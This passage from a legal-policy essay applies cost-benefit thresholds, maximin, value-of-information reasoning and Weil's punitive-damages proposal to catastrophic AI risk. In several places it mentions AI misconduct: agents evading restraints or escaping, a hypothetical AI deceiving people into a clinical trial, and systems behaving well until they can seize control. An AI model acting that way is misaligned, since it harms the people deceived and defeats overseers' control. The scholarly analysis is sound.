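The legal economist Louis Kaplow applies similar reasoning to the standard of proof. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) considers decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant, and argues that the state should prohibit an activity if the probability that it is harmful, times the gain from stopping it, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the loss from stopping it by mistake. "More likely than not" is the right test only if the gain and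 the loss are equal. If an accident would be terrible enough, even a small chance of one can justify refusing the licence. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) gives the example of a driving examiner, who should be surer about a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary motorist.

Kaplow's rule leads to the same threshold. The measure gains *eL* − *C* on average if the catastrophe would otherwise happen, and wastes *C* if it would not. It is therefore worthwhile if *p*(*eL* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

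Kaplow treats lawsuits over past conduct differently. A verdict cannot undo what the defendant did, so it mainly affects how other people behave in future. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also more harmless ones. The action threshold therefore suits regulators and requests for injunctions better than claims for damages. Even in an injunction case, the threshold helps a judge choose the remedy, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant broke the law.

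### Three measures and two forecasts

If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual world output, and each of three measures would remove 10% of the expected loss, then *eL* is $1 trillion for each measure. The table compares their thresholds with the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament. Those forecasts were for extinction, but they show what a disagreement of that size would mean for a smaller disaster.

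| Cost of the measure | Action threshold | If the chance is 0.38% | If the chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 billion | 1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $100 billion | 10% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Each measure would save $3.8 billion on average if the lower forecast is right and $30 billion if the higher one is. A regulator can therefore adopt a measure that costs less than $3.8 billion, or reject one that costs more than $30 billion, without deciding which forecast to believe. The experts' disagreement matters only for measures that cost between those amounts. A judge should ask what a proposed order would cost before hearing days of argument about the forecasts.

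The cost and the probability must cover the same period. A 3% chance by 2100 is only about 0.04% a year if the risk is constant. A measure that costs $1 billion a year is worth its cost only if the yearly chance is at least 0.1%, which is more than even the higher forecast implies. Comparing one year's cost with the risk for the rest of the century makes the measure look far better than it is.

### When the possible loss is enormous

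The threshold is much lower if *L* is human extinction. US agencies typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. The threshold for the $100 billion measure then falls from 10% to about 0.001%, and a $10 trillion measure would be worth taking at 0.38%. Counting future generations as well could justify almost any measure on almost any forecast.

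Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a chance the victim gives it, the stranger can name a death toll large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

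A forecast of 0.38% can be high enough to justify precautions, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. But the size of a possible loss should not excuse a lack of evidence. In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright accepted a lower probability of harm when the harm was more severe, while Germany's constitutional court refused to treat severity as a substitute for an account of how the disaster would happen.

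A court or agency can avoid the mugging by requiring a minimum of evidence before it weighs a threat. Gardiner's condition that the feared outcome be realistically possible is one such requirement. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) notes in a footnote that this condition is puzzling, because nobody can dismiss a threat as unrealistic without some estimate of its probability. But a judge can ask what observation or accepted theory supports each step of a forecast without assigning a probability to the whole. The mugger has no such support, whereas someone who warns of losing control of AI can at least point to agents that have evaded their restraints.

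Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes guidance to implement a similar requirement. An agency that could not quantify a risk would have to say so, explain why the risk matters to the decision, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. These steps closely follow rules for environmental reviews that the White House has since withdrawn.

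A drawback of a minimum requirement is that a harm counts for nothing until the evidence meets it, and then counts in full. For extinction, one new experiment could move *L* from zero to $80 quadrillion. An agency could make the jump smaller by setting *L* at the largest loss for which it has some evidence at every step, such as $10 trillion for an AI system that disables power grids. This would keep the least supported part of the forecast from determining the whole result, but it would lead the agency to do too little if the danger of extinction is real.

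### The other numbers in the formula

Experts have spent years estimating *p* and much less time on *e*, though an error in either matters equally. If the $10 billion measure removes 2% of the expected loss instead of 10%, its threshold probability rises from 1% to 5%, and the higher forecast no longer justifies it. A national rule that only moved dangerous research abroad might have an *e* close to zero. The 2025 survey on biological weapons is unusual because its forecasts imply an *e*, of about 73% for safeguards and DNA screening together.

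*C* is also partly a forecast, because it includes forgone benefits. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst risks of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Suppose a one-year halt postponed $1 trillion of such gains. With *L* at $10 trillion and *e* at 10%, the threshold would be 100%, so no forecast could justify the halt. Its supporters would have to show that it removes much more of the risk or that the loss could be far larger, usually by citing possible extinction.

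Some objections to the formula are about fairness. It adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so it could justify exposing a few people to great danger for everyone else's convenience. Congress often decides otherwise. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes an EPA rule that relied partly on a congressional policy of protecting the most vulnerable people, because the agency could not quantify some of the risks. Rights also limit the calculation. A government could not ban researchers from publishing warnings about AI just because the ban passed a cost-benefit test. The formula is best used to choose among measures that the law permits.

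### Acting without an agreed probability

A regulator can sometimes decide without a value for *p*. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile anywhere in that range. Regulators call this breakeven analysis. It works for the $1 billion measure in the table, but fails if the lowest possible benefit is less than the cost.

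For harder cases, some writers recommend maximin, which Tokson would apply to AI. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 essay explains why it needs limits. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid the small loss. A society that followed maximin and faced twenty possible catastrophes might also spend everything it had on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

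Sunstein therefore thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives, the options offer broadly similar gains, and avoiding the danger does not itself cause very large losses. Secure test environments for AI agents could easily meet these conditions, but a halt would not if AI turned out to be as useful as its developers expect. Sunstein thinks no simple rule will do in the hardest cases. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even at the risk of taking too many precautions.

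In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), Chicago law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that regulators should state a probability even when they have to guess. They imagine an experienced safety official who suspects that a chemical causes cancer but has no human studies to prove it. Protective masks would cost $1 million. Asked to be specific, the official guesses that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying, and that half will get ten headaches a year. At $6 million a life and $20 a headache, the masks are worth $6,010,000. The official's estimate is a better guess than the value of zero that an economist who insisted on proof would assign.

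Masur and Posner would make the agency publish the official's guess, say how confident it is, plan how to test the guess, and revisit the rule after perhaps one or five years. If the revised numbers no longer justified the rule, the agency would have to change or repeal it. An official could inflate the numbers to get a favourite rule approved, but reviewers could compare them with other agencies' estimates and with later outcomes.

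Few agencies come close to this. Of the 106 major federal rules that Masur and Posner examined from 2010 to 2013, only two had full estimates of both costs and benefits. Leaving benefits unquantified can hurt a regulator in court. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against an EPA limit on mercury from power plants. The limit would cost $9.6 billion, and the agency had put a dollar value on only about $5 million of the benefits from reducing mercury, though it had described many others in words. The EPA lost because it had ignored cost when it decided to regulate, but Masur and Posner think the gap between the two figures also influenced the justices.

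Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between a 10% and a 60% chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. Masur and Posner make the good reply that the agency will choose implicitly anyway. If it adopts the $10 billion measure in the table, it is acting as though the chance is above 1%. Recording the probability assumed for each rule would at least reveal whether the agency had used 0.01% when it rejected another. But their method depends on learning from results. The official in their example has seen many suspect chemicals turn out to be dangerous or harmless, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. The method would therefore suit estimates of how often AI agents escape much better than estimates of the chance of extinction.

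### Paying for information

A regulator can also estimate how much it would be worth to learn which forecast is right. Suppose it considers the 0.38% and 3% forecasts equally likely to be right. The average is 1.69%, so the $10 billion measure would save $16.9 billion on average, a net gain of $6.9 billion. If the regulator could first learn which forecast was right, it would adopt the measure only if the 3% forecast was right. It would then have an even chance of gaining $20 billion or spending nothing, an average gain of $10 billion. Knowing which forecast is right is therefore worth $3.1 billion, the difference between the two average gains.

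No study can settle that dispute completely, so real research would be worth less. But incident reports and independent tests that cost a few million dollars could easily be worth the money if they had a reasonable chance of changing a decision. Waiting for the results is also risky, because the catastrophe might come first. Sunstein notes that agencies usually cannot calculate this risk, because they lack the information they are waiting for.

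A reversible measure reduces the problem. If the $10 billion measure costs $2 billion a year for five years, a regulator can adopt it now and cancel it after a year if the evidence is reassuring. The regulator has then risked $2 billion instead of $10 billion and had some protection during that year. Reversibility also favours delaying the release of a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A regulator can lift the delay later, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Delay is never completely reversible, though, because ending it doesn't help a patient who died waiting for a medicine.

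### Punitive damages after a near miss

Hand's formula assumes that a careless defendant will have to pay. A company that caused a $10 trillion disaster could not pay for it, and after human extinction nobody could sue. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts should charge companies for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

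In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives people into taking part. Some of them fall ill. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the developer also took the risk that a more cunning system would behave well until it could do something much worse. Weil would let the jury add punitive damages for that risk.

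In a simplified example, a developer is about to release a system with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. The system also has a one in ten chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of damage. Extra testing would halve both chances and cost $20 million. Under ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay $5 million for near misses, so the testing would save it only $2.5 million and it has no financial reason to do it. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, the developer would expect to pay $105 million, and the testing would save it $52.5 million, well over the cost of the testing.

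Under the proposal, the plaintiff has suffered a real injury, so standing is much easier to show than in a suit to prevent extinction. The court also has an event to examine and does not have to order anyone to stop developing AI. But the jury would still need a forecast. According to Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, jurors would rely on experts to estimate the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person, knowing what the company knew or should have known, would have expected. Reasonable estimates may differ, and an eightfold disagreement over the probability would produce an eightfold difference in the award. The experts would also face the same objections to their numbers as Stuart Russell did.

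American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Weil wants strict liability, which already makes people who use explosives pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Legislators could adopt that for AI, but the constitutional limits on punitive damages are harder to avoid. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is twenty times. The Court has sometimes considered harm that a defendant could have caused, and in 1993 it upheld a $10 million award in a case with $19,000 of actual damages. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to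 the case, which would exclude harm to nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

The most serious objection is that companies might learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. In the example, the testing halved both risks, but a developer could instead train its system never to deceive trial volunteers without changing whatever would make it seize a larger opportunity. Weil accepts this concern and would give heavy weight to how closely the small harm tracks the large risk, though experts would then have to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

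Compulsory insurance could help with part of the problem, because insurers would have a financial reason to forecast accurately, at least for losses they could afford to cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the rules for nuclear power to argue that clear liability and compulsory insurance would direct money into modelling the risks and designing safer systems. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with higher requirements for more dangerous models.

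*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for relying on liability because it makes companies bear the cost of the risks they create, while other scholars think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulators act. But on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Weil accepts that liability cannot properly make a company pay for starting a race that makes its rivals careless, and that it works badly for catastrophes that give no warning. If the most dangerous AI systems are ones that behave well until they can no longer be stopped, there may be no near miss to sue over, and only rules made in advance could reduce the risk.
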